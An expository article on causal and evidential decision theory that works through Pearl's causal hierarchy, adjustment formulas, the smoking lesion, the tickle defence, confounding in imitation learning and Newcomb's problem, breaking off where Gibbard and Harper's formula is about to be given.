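# Observing, Intervening and Imagining in Causal Decision Theory: How an Agent Evaluates and Carries Out a Choice

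## Three ways to ask what an act leads to

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about. In its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should judge an act by what it would be evidence for. Philosophers worked out both theories between the 1960s and the early 1980s. Since the 1990s, computer scientists and statisticians have developed a mathematics of cause and effect that gives the two theories a common notation. With the same mathematics, an agent can evaluate an act in a third way, by asking what a different act would have brought about, given what the agent was already inclined to do. Agents who agree about every fact of a case can still choose different acts if they evaluate them in different ways.

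### Expected utility and the word "if"

All of these evaluations use expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number representing how much the agent values it. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the idea with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose passing adds 100 to his utility, studying subtracts 10, and his chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.5 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has 0.5 × 100 = 50.

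The phrase "his chance of passing if he studies" has two readings, one of which is a conditional probability. The probability of S conditional on A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A), or the share of A-cases in which S also holds. It measures how strongly A indicates S, and A can indicate S without influencing it. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that does so 10% of the time. Before any toss, the chance of heads on the second toss is 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, that chance rises to 0.82, because the first result is evidence about the bias. But the first result doesn't affect the second. If someone places the coin heads up on the table without tossing it, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 0.5.

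On the other reading, the phrase is about what the act would cause. EDT takes the evidential reading and recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's performing it, E[U | A=a]. CDT takes the causal reading and recommends the act with the highest expected utility when the probabilities reflect what the act would cause. In causal models, this is E[U | do(a)], the expected utility when an intervention sets the act to a. The two readings agree for the student, since studying is a sign of passing largely because it helps him pass. They differ when something else links act and outcome, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

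### A clinic written as equations

A structural causal model consists of unobserved background variables, a probability distribution over them, the variables inside the model, and a function for each inside variable that computes its value from its direct causes and background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables. The models used here contain no causal loops, so once the background variables have values, applying the functions in causal order gives a single value for every other variable.

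Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use a small example that earlier work on causal inference had also used. A clinic treats patients with a chronic disease. The background variable U is the patient's age, rescaled so that it is uniform between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment X=0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment X=1 to everyone else. Recovery, Y=1, depends on age and on the treatment. Park and Lee leave the harm from treatment 1 as an adjustable number; with that number at 0.1, the equations are:

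- X = 1 if U < 0.8, and X = 0 otherwise
- Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1X, and Y = 0 otherwise

(The letter U is customary both for utility and for background variables. In the clinic U is always age, and the utility is simply Y: 1 for a recovery and 0 for none. Since Y is 0 or 1, its expected value E[Y] is also the recovery rate.)

One patient is one unit of this system. Raghavan and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* (2024), use "unit" for any discrete episode of a system's behaviour, so that a round on a slot machine counts as one, and so can a single decision. The equations sort the clinic's units into four age bands:

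| Age band | Share of patients | Treatment the physician gives | Recovers with treatment 0? | Recovers with treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | No | No |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0. Everyone who would recover with treatment 1 would also recover with treatment 0, but the patients in the second band would recover only with treatment 0.

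The causal graph of such a model has a node for each variable inside the model and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first appears in the equation for the second. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unobserved cause. The clinic's graph has an arrow from X to Y, because treatment affects recovery, and a two-headed arrow between X and Y, because age affects both. Age is a confounder, a common cause of the act and the outcome, so treatment and recovery would be correlated even if the treatments did nothing.

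The graph leaves out most of the model. Park and Lee give a second model that has four independent background variables instead of one, and its graph is the same. The assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. For example, the absence of an arrow from Y to X rules out any effect of recovery on the choice of treatment.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

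Imagine first an observer who does not know the patients' ages and merely records treatments and recoveries. Among patients who received treatment 0, the recovery rate is

P(Y=1 | X=0) = P(U < 0.4 | U ≥ 0.8) = 0,

and among those who received treatment 1 it is

P(Y=1 | X=1) = P(U < 0.3 | U < 0.8) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

On these figures treatment 1 looks much the better of the two.

Now suppose that a new rule obliges the clinic to give every patient the same treatment. An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to x by replacing the equation that normally produces it, with all other equations left as they are. Under do(X=0) the first equation becomes X = 0 for everyone, and the second then gives recovery whenever U is below 0.4:

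P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = P(U < 0.4) = 0.4.

Under do(X=1) the threshold is 0.3:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(U < 0.3) = 0.3.

The ranking has reversed. Conditioning on X=0 selects the oldest fifth of patients, who do not recover with either treatment, so treatment 0 looks useless. The mix of ages stays the same when X=0 is set by intervention. A randomised trial does the same physically, because a coin toss replaces the physician's judgement and treatment is no longer correlated with age.

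The potential response Y_x is the value Y would take for a given unit if X were set to x. In the clinic, each patient has two potential responses, Y_0 and Y_1, and the last two columns of the table of age bands list both. The average of Y_x over all patients is the interventional figure, so E[Y_0] = 0.4 and E[Y_1] = 0.3.

Potential responses also make it possible to ask about a particular group of patients. Take those to whom the physicians would give treatment 1 if left to themselves. How would they do with treatment 0? The calculation has three steps. It keeps only the values of U that lead to X=1 under the original equations (those below 0.8), works out Y for each of them with X set to 0, and divides the share that recovers by the share kept:

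E[Y_0 | X=1] = P(U < 0.4 and U < 0.8) / P(U < 0.8) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

With treatment 1, the same patients recover at a rate of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. This matches the observed rate because these patients would have received treatment 1 anyway, so setting it changes nothing. The patients to whom the physicians would give treatment 0 never recover, whichever treatment they get. Weighting the groups by size gives the interventional recovery rates of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1.

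These calculations belong to the observational, interventional and counterfactual layers of a hierarchy. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) calls it the Pearl Causal Hierarchy, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and pairs the layers with seeing, doing and imagining respectively.

| Layer | Question about the clinic | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
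|---|---|---|---|
| 1, observational | How often do patients recover who received this treatment? | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2, interventional | How often would patients recover if everyone received it? | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3, counterfactual | How often would patients recover with it, if the physicians would have given them treatment 1? | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3, counterfactual | How often would patients recover with it, if the physicians would have given them treatment 0? | 0 | 0 |

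A question belongs to layer 3 when it combines facts about the same unit from two versions of the world. For example, "the physician would give this patient treatment 1" describes the clinic as it normally runs, while "the patient would recover with treatment 0" describes the clinic after an intervention. An interventional question involves only one version at a time.

A complete structural causal model can be used to answer questions at every layer. Information that answers questions at one layer also answers those at the layers below, but data from a lower layer almost always leave questions at a higher layer open. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) distinguishes layer 3 from layer 2 on the grounds that nobody can rerun a drug trial on the people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it.

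### Two ways of acting by observing

"Acting by observing" can mean two different things. An agent may follow its inclinations and change nothing. This is the natural policy, and its expected result is the plain average E[Y]. Raghavan and Bareinboim treat it as a strategy with no input and no intervention, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe such an agent as one that does not look for anything better than its natural predilections. Alternatively, the agent may compare the average E[U | A=a] for each act and choose the act with the highest. This is the observational rule, which is the rule of EDT, and an agent that follows it may well go against its inclination.

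The difference happens not to show in the clinic's overall recovery rate. Left alone, its physicians achieve a rate of 0.3. An administrator who observed rates of 0 and 0.375 and ordered treatment 1 for everyone would also achieve 0.3, because the oldest patients do not recover in either case.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues give a second medical example. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Of these people, 95% have hypertension, and nobody else does. Physicians prescribe a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest. Resistant patients always survive with the drug and survive 70% of the time without it. Patients without resistance never survive with the drug and survive 30% of the time without it.

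Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. If everyone had to take it, only the resistant 25% would survive, whereas 40% would survive if nobody took it, so the ranking reverses here too. The physicians' own practice does better than either uniform policy. They prescribe the drug to 29% of patients, so overall survival is 0.29 × 0.741 + 0.71 × 0.320, or about 44%. An official who gave everyone the drug because of the observed rates would lower survival from 44% to 25%, although both the official and the physicians could say they were going by observation.

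The official's policy uses frequencies from other people's choices, whereas EDT itself uses the agent's own probabilities, conditional on everything the agent knows. These probabilities may differ from the frequencies among patients whose physicians chose in the ordinary way.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Philosophers of decision often use "counterfactual" for a conditional about what would follow from a present choice, such as "if I did a, outcome o would result". In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed that an agent should weight outcomes by the probabilities of such conditionals instead of by conditional probabilities. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this proposal into an early version of CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden has suggested renaming the theory "counterfactual decision theory" because of its close connection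 to these conditionals, though J. Dimitri Gallow considers the change unnecessary.

This conditional belongs to layer 2 of the causal hierarchy. It concerns only the version of the world in which the agent does a, and does not refer to what the agent actually did or was going to do. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues point out that Lewis would have written "Y would be 1 if X were 1" as a counterfactual conditional, although their notation places it in layer 2. A sentence's grammar is therefore a poor guide to its layer. For example, Pearl asks what will happen if a firm doubles its price, but one could equally ask what would happen had the price been twice its current value.

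In the causal-model literature, a counterfactual usually means a layer-3 quantity, one that also conditions on what actually happened. Pearl's standard example is "What if I had acted differently". *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically prospective and counterfactual questions as retrospective. In the clinic, a retrospective question might concern a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover. Such patients have U between 0.3 and 0.8, and only those with U between 0.3 and 0.4 would have recovered with treatment 0. The chance that this patient would have recovered with treatment 0 is therefore 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. This figure may matter to a court or to the patient's family, but it can't guide the choice of treatment because it depends on the outcome.

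A layer-3 quantity can still guide a choice if it conditions only on information the agent has before choosing. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe a gambler who catches himself just as he is about to play a machine, and they read E[Y_x | X=x'] as the expected result of playing x "given that I am about to play" x'. On this reading, x' is the agent's inclination, the act the agent would perform if it did not reconsider. Park and Lee read the same expression as an average over units whose observed treatment is x'. The two readings agree as long as the data come from units that followed their inclinations, because the observed act is then the same as the inclination.

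This gives the counterfactual rule, which is to choose the act x with the highest E[Y_x | X=x']. Under this rule, a physician in the clinic who is about to give treatment 1 should give treatment 0 instead, because 0.5 exceeds 0.375. For the oldest patients, the rule favors neither treatment. The recovery rate is 0.4, no better than under the interventional rule, where everyone gets treatment 0.

In the example with the drug and hypertension, patients whose physicians would give them the drug survive at a rate of 0.74 with it and 0.60 without it. Those whose physicians would withhold it survive at a rate of 0.05 with it and 0.32 without it. The counterfactual rule therefore agrees with the physicians' inclination in both cases and keeps overall survival at 0.44. The interventional rule, applied without regard to inclinations, withholds the drug from everyone, and survival is 0.40. The official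 who goes by the observed rates gives it to everyone, and survival is 0.25. The physicians' inclination is useful because they have seen whether the patient has hypertension, so knowing it gives some of that information to someone who has not.

These figures come from a model whose equations are fully known. Without the equations, an agent would need data on what happens when it acts against its inclination. Such data belong to layer 3, and Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, dispute the common belief that no experiment can sample from that layer.

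## Judging acts from passive observation

The observational rule goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey calculated the expected utility of an act a as

E[U | A=a] = Σ_s P(s | a) × U(a, s),

where s runs over the possible states of the world and U(a, s) is the utility of performing a in state s. The formula contains no causal terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey left them out for the sake of parsimony. Gibbard and Harper called the result an act's "value" and interpreted it as news value, a measure of how good a sign the act is.

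An agent can estimate these probabilities from records of acts and outcomes, without an experiment or a theory of what causes what. It must give each act a nonzero probability, since P(s | a) is undefined when P(a) is zero. Isaac Levi considers this a mistake because he thinks a deliberating agent has no degrees of belief about what it will do. James Joyce replies that such an agent may legitimately assign probabilities to its own acts.

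### The smoking lesion

In reality smoking causes lung cancer. The smoking lesion is a fictional case in which it does not. Half the population has a lesion that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Of the carriers, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Cancer strikes 60% of carriers and 10% of others, whatever they do. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are:

| Group | People | Cancer cases |
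|---|---|---|
| Carriers who smoke | 400 | 240 |
| Carriers who abstain | 100 | 60 |
| Non-carriers who smoke | 100 | 10 |
| Non-carriers who abstain | 400 | 40 |

Of the 500 smokers, 250 get cancer, and of the 500 abstainers, 100 do. The conditional risks are therefore 0.50 and 0.20. Suppose smoking is worth +10 to the agent and cancer −100. Then

E[U | smoke] = 10 − 0.50 × 100 = −40,

E[U | abstain] = 0 − 0.20 × 100 = −20,

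and an agent that follows the observational rule abstains.

But abstaining does not protect anyone. For carriers, smoking has an expected utility of −50 and abstaining −60. For non-carriers, the figures are 0 and −10, so smoking is better by 10 in both groups. The observational rule favors abstaining because it compares the risk among smokers, 80% of whom are carriers, with the risk among abstainers, only 20% of whom are carriers.

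An intervention on smoking would leave the mixture alone. Half the population would carry the lesion whether everyone smoked or nobody did, and the risk would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 either way. The expected utilities are then −25 for smoking and −35 for abstaining, so the interventional rule recommends smoking. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the groups (l stands for having or lacking the lesion):

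P(cancer | a) = Σ_l P(cancer | a, l) × P(l | a)

P(cancer | do(a)) = Σ_l P(cancer | a, l) × P(l)

### When seeing can replace doing

Statisticians call the second calculation adjusting for the lesion. It needs only passive records, as long as they show who has the lesion. The back-door criterion gives conditions under which such an adjustment yields the effect of an act.

A path in a causal graph is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path begins with an arrow into the act, such as smoking ← lesion → cancer. It can create a correlation between act and outcome even if the act has no effect. As Bareinboim and colleagues state the criterion in their account of the causal hierarchy, a set of variables Z satisfies it for an act X and an outcome Y if

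- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, that is, a direct or indirect effect of it, and
- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

If the records include such a set Z, then P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z). When there are no back-door paths, as in a randomised trial, Z can be empty, so the observational and interventional rules agree.

The first condition stops an analyst from removing part of the effect. If studying helps a student pass by improving his understanding, comparing students with equal understanding will make studying look useless.

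For the second condition, Z can block a path by containing a common cause or an intermediate step on it. A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, blocks the path as long as Z contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. Suppose a college admits exactly those applicants who are good at mathematics, sport or both, and the two talents are unrelated among applicants. Among the college's students, those who are bad at mathematics will all be good at sport. Adjusting for admission would therefore create a correlation between the two talents, so adding variables to Z can make an estimate worse.

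The back-door criterion follows from the do-calculus, a set of three rules that Pearl introduced in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The rule for replacing doing with seeing is rule 2, which Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, gives as

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w).

It holds if Y and Z are independent given X and W in the graph left after deleting all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z. Z is now the act in question, and X and W may be empty. Deleting the arrows out of Z removes its effects from the graph. If Z and Y are independent in what remains, the association between them in the records reflects only the effect of Z.

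In the smoking lesion, the derivation has three steps:

1. By ordinary probability theory, P(cancer | do(a)) = Σ_l P(cancer | do(a), l) × P(l | do(a)).
2. Smoking does not affect the lesion, so rule 3, which allows the removal of an intervention that makes no difference, turns P(l | do(a)) into P(l).
3. Once the arrows out of smoking are gone, smoking and cancer are independent given the lesion. Rule 2 therefore turns P(cancer | do(a), l) into P(cancer | a, l).

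The result is the adjustment formula, which gives 0.35.

The do-calculus also covers cases in which the confounder is missing from the records. Suppose nobody can detect the lesion, but the records show who has tar in their lungs. Suppose also that smoking could cause cancer only through tar, and that the lesion affects tar only through smoking. Some smokers have no tar and some abstainers do. Half of the smokers with tar get cancer, and so do half of the smokers without it. Among abstainers the risk is 20% with or without tar. Tar therefore makes no difference to cancer, and neither does smoking. The corresponding formula, known as the front-door adjustment, is

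P(y | do(x)) = Σ_t P(t | x) × Σ_x' P(y | t, x') × P(x'),

where t is the presence or absence of tar. The inner sum is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35 in both cases, so the formula yields the correct risk without any data on the lesion.

An effect is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observational distribution also give the same value for the effect. Pearl reports that the do-calculus is complete for identifying effects, so if no sequence of its rules removes every do(x) from the expression for an effect, the graph and the passive data do not determine that effect.

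### Acts that never occur in some groups

The adjustment formula contains the term P(y | x, z) for every group z, and this term is undefined if nobody in the group performs x. Positivity is the requirement that every act have a non-zero probability in every group. The smoking lesion example meets it, because 100 carriers abstain and 100 non-carriers smoke. If all carriers smoked and nobody else did, the term would be undefined for abstaining carriers, because the records would contain none.

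The clinic from the previous section fails this test in every age group. Suppose an analyst obtained the patients' ages, so that adjusting for age would block the back-door path. Only the oldest fifth receive treatment 0, so the formula for that treatment becomes

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.8 × P(Y=1 | X=0, U < 0.8) + 0.2 × 0,

and no patient in the records supplies the missing probability. The clinic's equations gave it as 0.5, but an analyst who had the equations would not need the records. For treatment 1, the missing term is the recovery rate of the oldest fifth.

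In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity. In a deterministic failure, members of a group never perform the act, or cannot, as in the clinic. In a stochastic failure, the group has some chance of performing the act but the sample happens to contain no case of it, and this is the only kind of failure that a larger sample can fix.

The problem also affects the do-calculus. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) gives an example in which methods based on the calculus return a formula for an effect that the data do not determine, because some combinations of acts have probability zero. Additional assumptions can sometimes make up for the missing data. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) describes how data on variables between the act and the outcome can help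 in a group where the act never occurs. But to estimate the effect for the whole population, a researcher must find every such group, which is difficult when many variables define the groups. Finer groups leave less room for confounding but are more likely to contain only one act.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

All of these methods start from a causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that no amount of observational data can replace the graph.

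According to the theorem, the layers of the causal hierarchy almost never collapse. A higher layer collapses to a lower one, relative to the true model, if every model that agrees with the true one on all lower-layer questions also agrees with it on all higher-layer questions. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, correlations alone would be enough to answer every question about interventions.

"Almost never" means that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Such models do exist. In one, X is a fair coin toss and Y always copies X. Every model that matches this one on observations and interventions also matches it on counterfactuals, so layer 3 collapses to layer 2. Even the slightest noise in the copying can break the match.

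Between layers 1 and 2 there are no exceptions. For every model there is another with the same observational distribution and different effects of interventions. The proof covers two cases:

- If some variable in the true model depends on another, the second model removes all such dependence and reproduces the correlations with a single hidden common cause.
- If no variable depends on another, the second model adds an effect that leaves no trace in the observations.

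Passive observation can hide a treatment's effect. Consider two models in which independent fair coins, U1 and U2, each take the value 0 or 1 and determine treatment and recovery. In the first model, a patient is treated exactly when U1 = 1 and recovers exactly when U2 = 1, so treatment does nothing. In the second, a patient is treated exactly when the coins match. The patient recovers if U1 = 1, and also if U1 = 0, U2 = 1 and the patient is treated. Without intervention, patients with U1 = 0 and U2 = 1 are never treated, because their coins differ. Both models produce all four combinations of treatment and recovery equally often, but treating everyone leaves the recovery rate at 1/2 in the first model and raises it to 3/4 in the second.

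The smoking lesion poses the same difficulty for anyone who lacks data on the lesion. Cancer risks of 0.50 for smokers and 0.20 for abstainers fit the lesion model as well as they fit a model with no lesion, in which smoking itself raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.50. The interventional rule recommends smoking in the lesion model and abstaining in the other. A larger sample cannot distinguish the two models, because both predict the same records.

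Bareinboim and colleagues point out that causal inference from passive data is still possible. The theorem compares the true model with every other model over the same variables, and a causal graph excludes many of those models. Passive data determine every interventional probability if the graph has no unobserved confounders and positivity holds, and they determine some if there are unobserved confounders.

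The graph must contain causal information, though, not just a list of which variables are statistically independent. Suppose X is a fair coin toss, Z copies X with a 10% error rate, and Y copies Z with a 10% error rate. The reverse chain, from Y to Z to X, yields the same joint distribution and therefore the same independences. But setting X to 1 raises the probability that Y=1 from 0.5 to 0.82 in the first chain and leaves it at 0.5 in the reverse chain. An analyst who knows that X happens before Z and Z before Y can rule out the reverse chain, but the joint distribution does not include that order.

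Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that any assumption that would generally let researchers infer counterfactual probabilities (layer 3) from experimental ones (layer 2) is impossible to verify statistically. This remains true even if they know the order of the variables in time.

### Bounds on an effect that the data do not determine

Even when an effect is not identifiable, passive data exclude some values for it. The reason is that the units in the records either performed x or did not:

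P(Y=1 | do(x)) = P(Y=1, X=x) + P(Y_x=1, X≠x).

The first term comes straight from the records, because units that performed x show what happens to them under x. The second term concerns units that did something else. It may be as low as 0 or as high as P(X≠x). Therefore

P(Y=1, X=x) ≤ P(Y=1 | do(x)) ≤ P(Y=1, X=x) + P(X≠x).

Applied to the two examples, with the lesion missing from the records, the bounds are:

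| Outcome and act | Rate among those who performed the act | Bounds on the rate under intervention | True rate under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, smoking | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Cancer, abstaining | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Recovery, treatment 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Recovery, treatment 1 | 0.375 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 |

In the clinic, data on age would not narrow these bounds, because the physicians never give both treatments to patients of the same age.

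Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models that show how wide the range can be. The models have the same observational distribution and the same graph, with an arrow from X to Y and a hidden confounder. Half of the units have X=1, and a quarter of those have Y=1, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) must lie between 1/8 and 5/8. It is 1/4 in one model and 5/8, the upper bound, in the other.

With two acts and a yes-or-no outcome, bounds of this kind can never establish which act makes the outcome more likely, because the interval of possible differences between the two rates always has width 1 and includes zero. For smoking and cancer, the interval runs from 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35 to 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. The utility of smoking could be anywhere from −65 to −15, and that of abstaining anywhere from −60 to −10.

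The range narrows if the agent also knows that smoking never prevents cancer. The cancer rate then could not fall below the present overall rate of 0.35 if everyone smoked, or rise above it if everyone abstained. This puts the cancer rate between 0.35 and 0.75 under smoking and between 0.10 and 0.35 under abstaining. The expected utility of smoking now lies between −65 and −25, and that of abstaining between −35 and −10. These ranges still overlap, so the agent needs either more knowledge or a rule for choosing under this uncertainty, such as picking the act with the best worst case. In the clinic, that rule selects treatment 1, which ensures a recovery rate of at least 0.30, although treatment 0 would in fact achieve 0.40.

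### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have another answer to the smoking lesion. In the calculation that favoured abstaining, the agent's act is its only evidence of whether it has the lesion, but an agent usually knows something about its own motives. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this point into the tickle defence in the early 1980s.

Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), and everyone can tell whether they have it. The craving occurs in 87.5% of carriers and 12.5% of others. Of the people with the craving, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% do. So 80% of carriers and 20% of others smoke, as in the original case.

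An agent who notices the craving should already assign probability 0.875 to having the lesion. Its cancer risk is 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.5375. Its choice to smoke or abstain gives no further evidence about the lesion, because smoking depends on the lesion only through the craving. Given the craving, smoking has an expected utility of −43.75 and abstaining −53.75. For an agent without the craving, the risk is 0.1625, and the expected utilities are −6.25 for smoking and −16.25 for abstaining. Under the observational rule, smoking is now the better choice in both cases, by the same margin of 10 as under the interventional rule.

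Philosophers say that the craving "screens off" the act from the disease. In the causal graph, the craving lies on the only back-door path, smoking ← craving ← lesion → cancer, and conditioning on it blocks that path, so it satisfies the back-door criterion. An agent that notices its craving by introspection and takes it into account is therefore adjusting for the confounder. Eells argued more generally that such hidden causes affect a rational agent's choice only through its beliefs and desires. If the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, EDT should lead to the same choice as CDT without using any causal concepts.

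Critics doubt that agents have enough self-knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, David Lewis and John Pollock object that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or do not choose according to them. They argue that a decision theory should give these agents good advice too. Paul Horwich adds that an agent may know that its choice comes from its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it. In that case, the choice may still be informative.

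To illustrate the objection, suppose the lesion also weakens self-control in a way that nobody can feel. Among people with the craving, carriers smoke 90% of the time and others only 50%. For someone with the craving, the probability of having the lesion is now 0.93 conditional on smoking and 0.58 conditional on abstaining. The corresponding cancer risks are 0.56 and 0.39, and the expected utilities are −46 for smoking and −39 for abstaining. The observational rule again recommends abstaining, although smoking is still better by 10 for both carriers and non-carriers. The agent cannot tell from its calculation that it has missed the lesion's effect on self-control.

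Eells responded to Horwich's objection with a version in which the agent's evidence changes as it deliberates. Howard Sobel argued that this version still leaves EDT and CDT in disagreement in some cases, and that even where EDT recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reason. Simon Huttegger (2023) used a model of gradual deliberation to reconcile EDT and CDT in Newcomb's problem. He notes that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

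The defence also fails if an agent knows its motives so well that it is certain what it will do. The agent then assigns probability zero to the alternatives, so their conditional expected utilities are undefined, for the same reason that the clinic's records could not supply the missing recovery rates.

### Learning to act from records of others

Programs that learn to act by predicting what people do can make a similar error about their own acts. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this error with a game in which one box contains a prize and another a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

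Now the model chooses a box itself without knowing where the prize is, picking each box with probability 1/2. If it conditions on its choice as though the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is 1/2, which the model gets by treating its choice as an intervention. Like the lesion, the prize's location is a hidden cause of both the recorded acts and their outcomes.

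The error can build up over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25% of the time. The expert in the model's records chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. They ran three 20-round simulations in which the model conditioned on its own past acts and three in which it treated them as interventions. With conditioning, one run chose the same inferior arm 19 times, another chose a different inferior arm 14 times, and the third settled on the best arm. With interventions, every run chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds.

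The repetition follows from the probabilities. An expert is six times as likely to choose an arm if it is the best one as if another arm is. The best arm is a third as likely as an inferior one to pay nothing. After a pull that pays nothing, a model that treats its own pull as the expert's therefore doubles the odds that the arm is the best (6 × 1/3 = 2). Under an intervention, the factor of six disappears, and the odds fall to a third of their previous value.

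The error does not arise if the model can observe everything that guided the expert, and it is small if the model's observations reveal most of it. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model on its own trajectories while an expert reveals at each step what they would have done. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace this expert, because once the model departs from what was recorded, the record does not show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with the model's action may come from a situation that differs in ways the model cannot observe.

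*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports a related experiment in which an agent was trained to open a padlock using records of experts who knew the combination. It set the digits that were always the same, guessed the rest, and then acted as though the padlock were open. Further training on the agent's own outputs reduced the problem.

Work on imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's behaviour, treats such errors as a form of hidden confounding. The standard example is a driving program that can see the dashboard brake light. The light tends to be on when the human driver keeps braking, so the program may learn to brake because the light is on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) identifies the hidden confounder as the hazard that made the driver brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient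 Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same framework and also includes the errors that Ortega and colleagues describe.

Repetition alone is weak evidence that a system has made this mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six small language models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, that issue commands to software tools. After a command failed and the transcript recorded both the command and the error message, the probability of repeating it, among four candidate commands, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The command's presence in the transcript alone accounted for 83% of the effect, which suggests copying rather than an inference about what an expert would have known. Replacing the command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

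## Calculating what an act would bring about

CDT keeps the form of Jeffrey's calculation but replaces the conditional probability P(s | a) with a measure of what the act would cause. Its founders proposed several such measures, and each requires the agent to know something different. Newcomb's problem is the standard case for comparing these measures with EDT. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

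### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or nothing if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and also that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

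| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With utility counted in dollars, EDT values the acts at

E[U | one-box] = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000,

E[U | two-box] = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

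The dominance argument supports two-boxing. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is in the box, and $1,000 instead of nothing if the box is empty. The predictor has already acted, so the choice can't change what is in the box, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either case.

The argument depends on the premise that the act does not influence the state. The student who decided not to study also argued from dominance, but the premise is false in his case.

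### Probabilities of conditionals

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. Write a □→ s for "if the agent did a, s would be the case". Their formula, which follows Stalnaker's proposal, is

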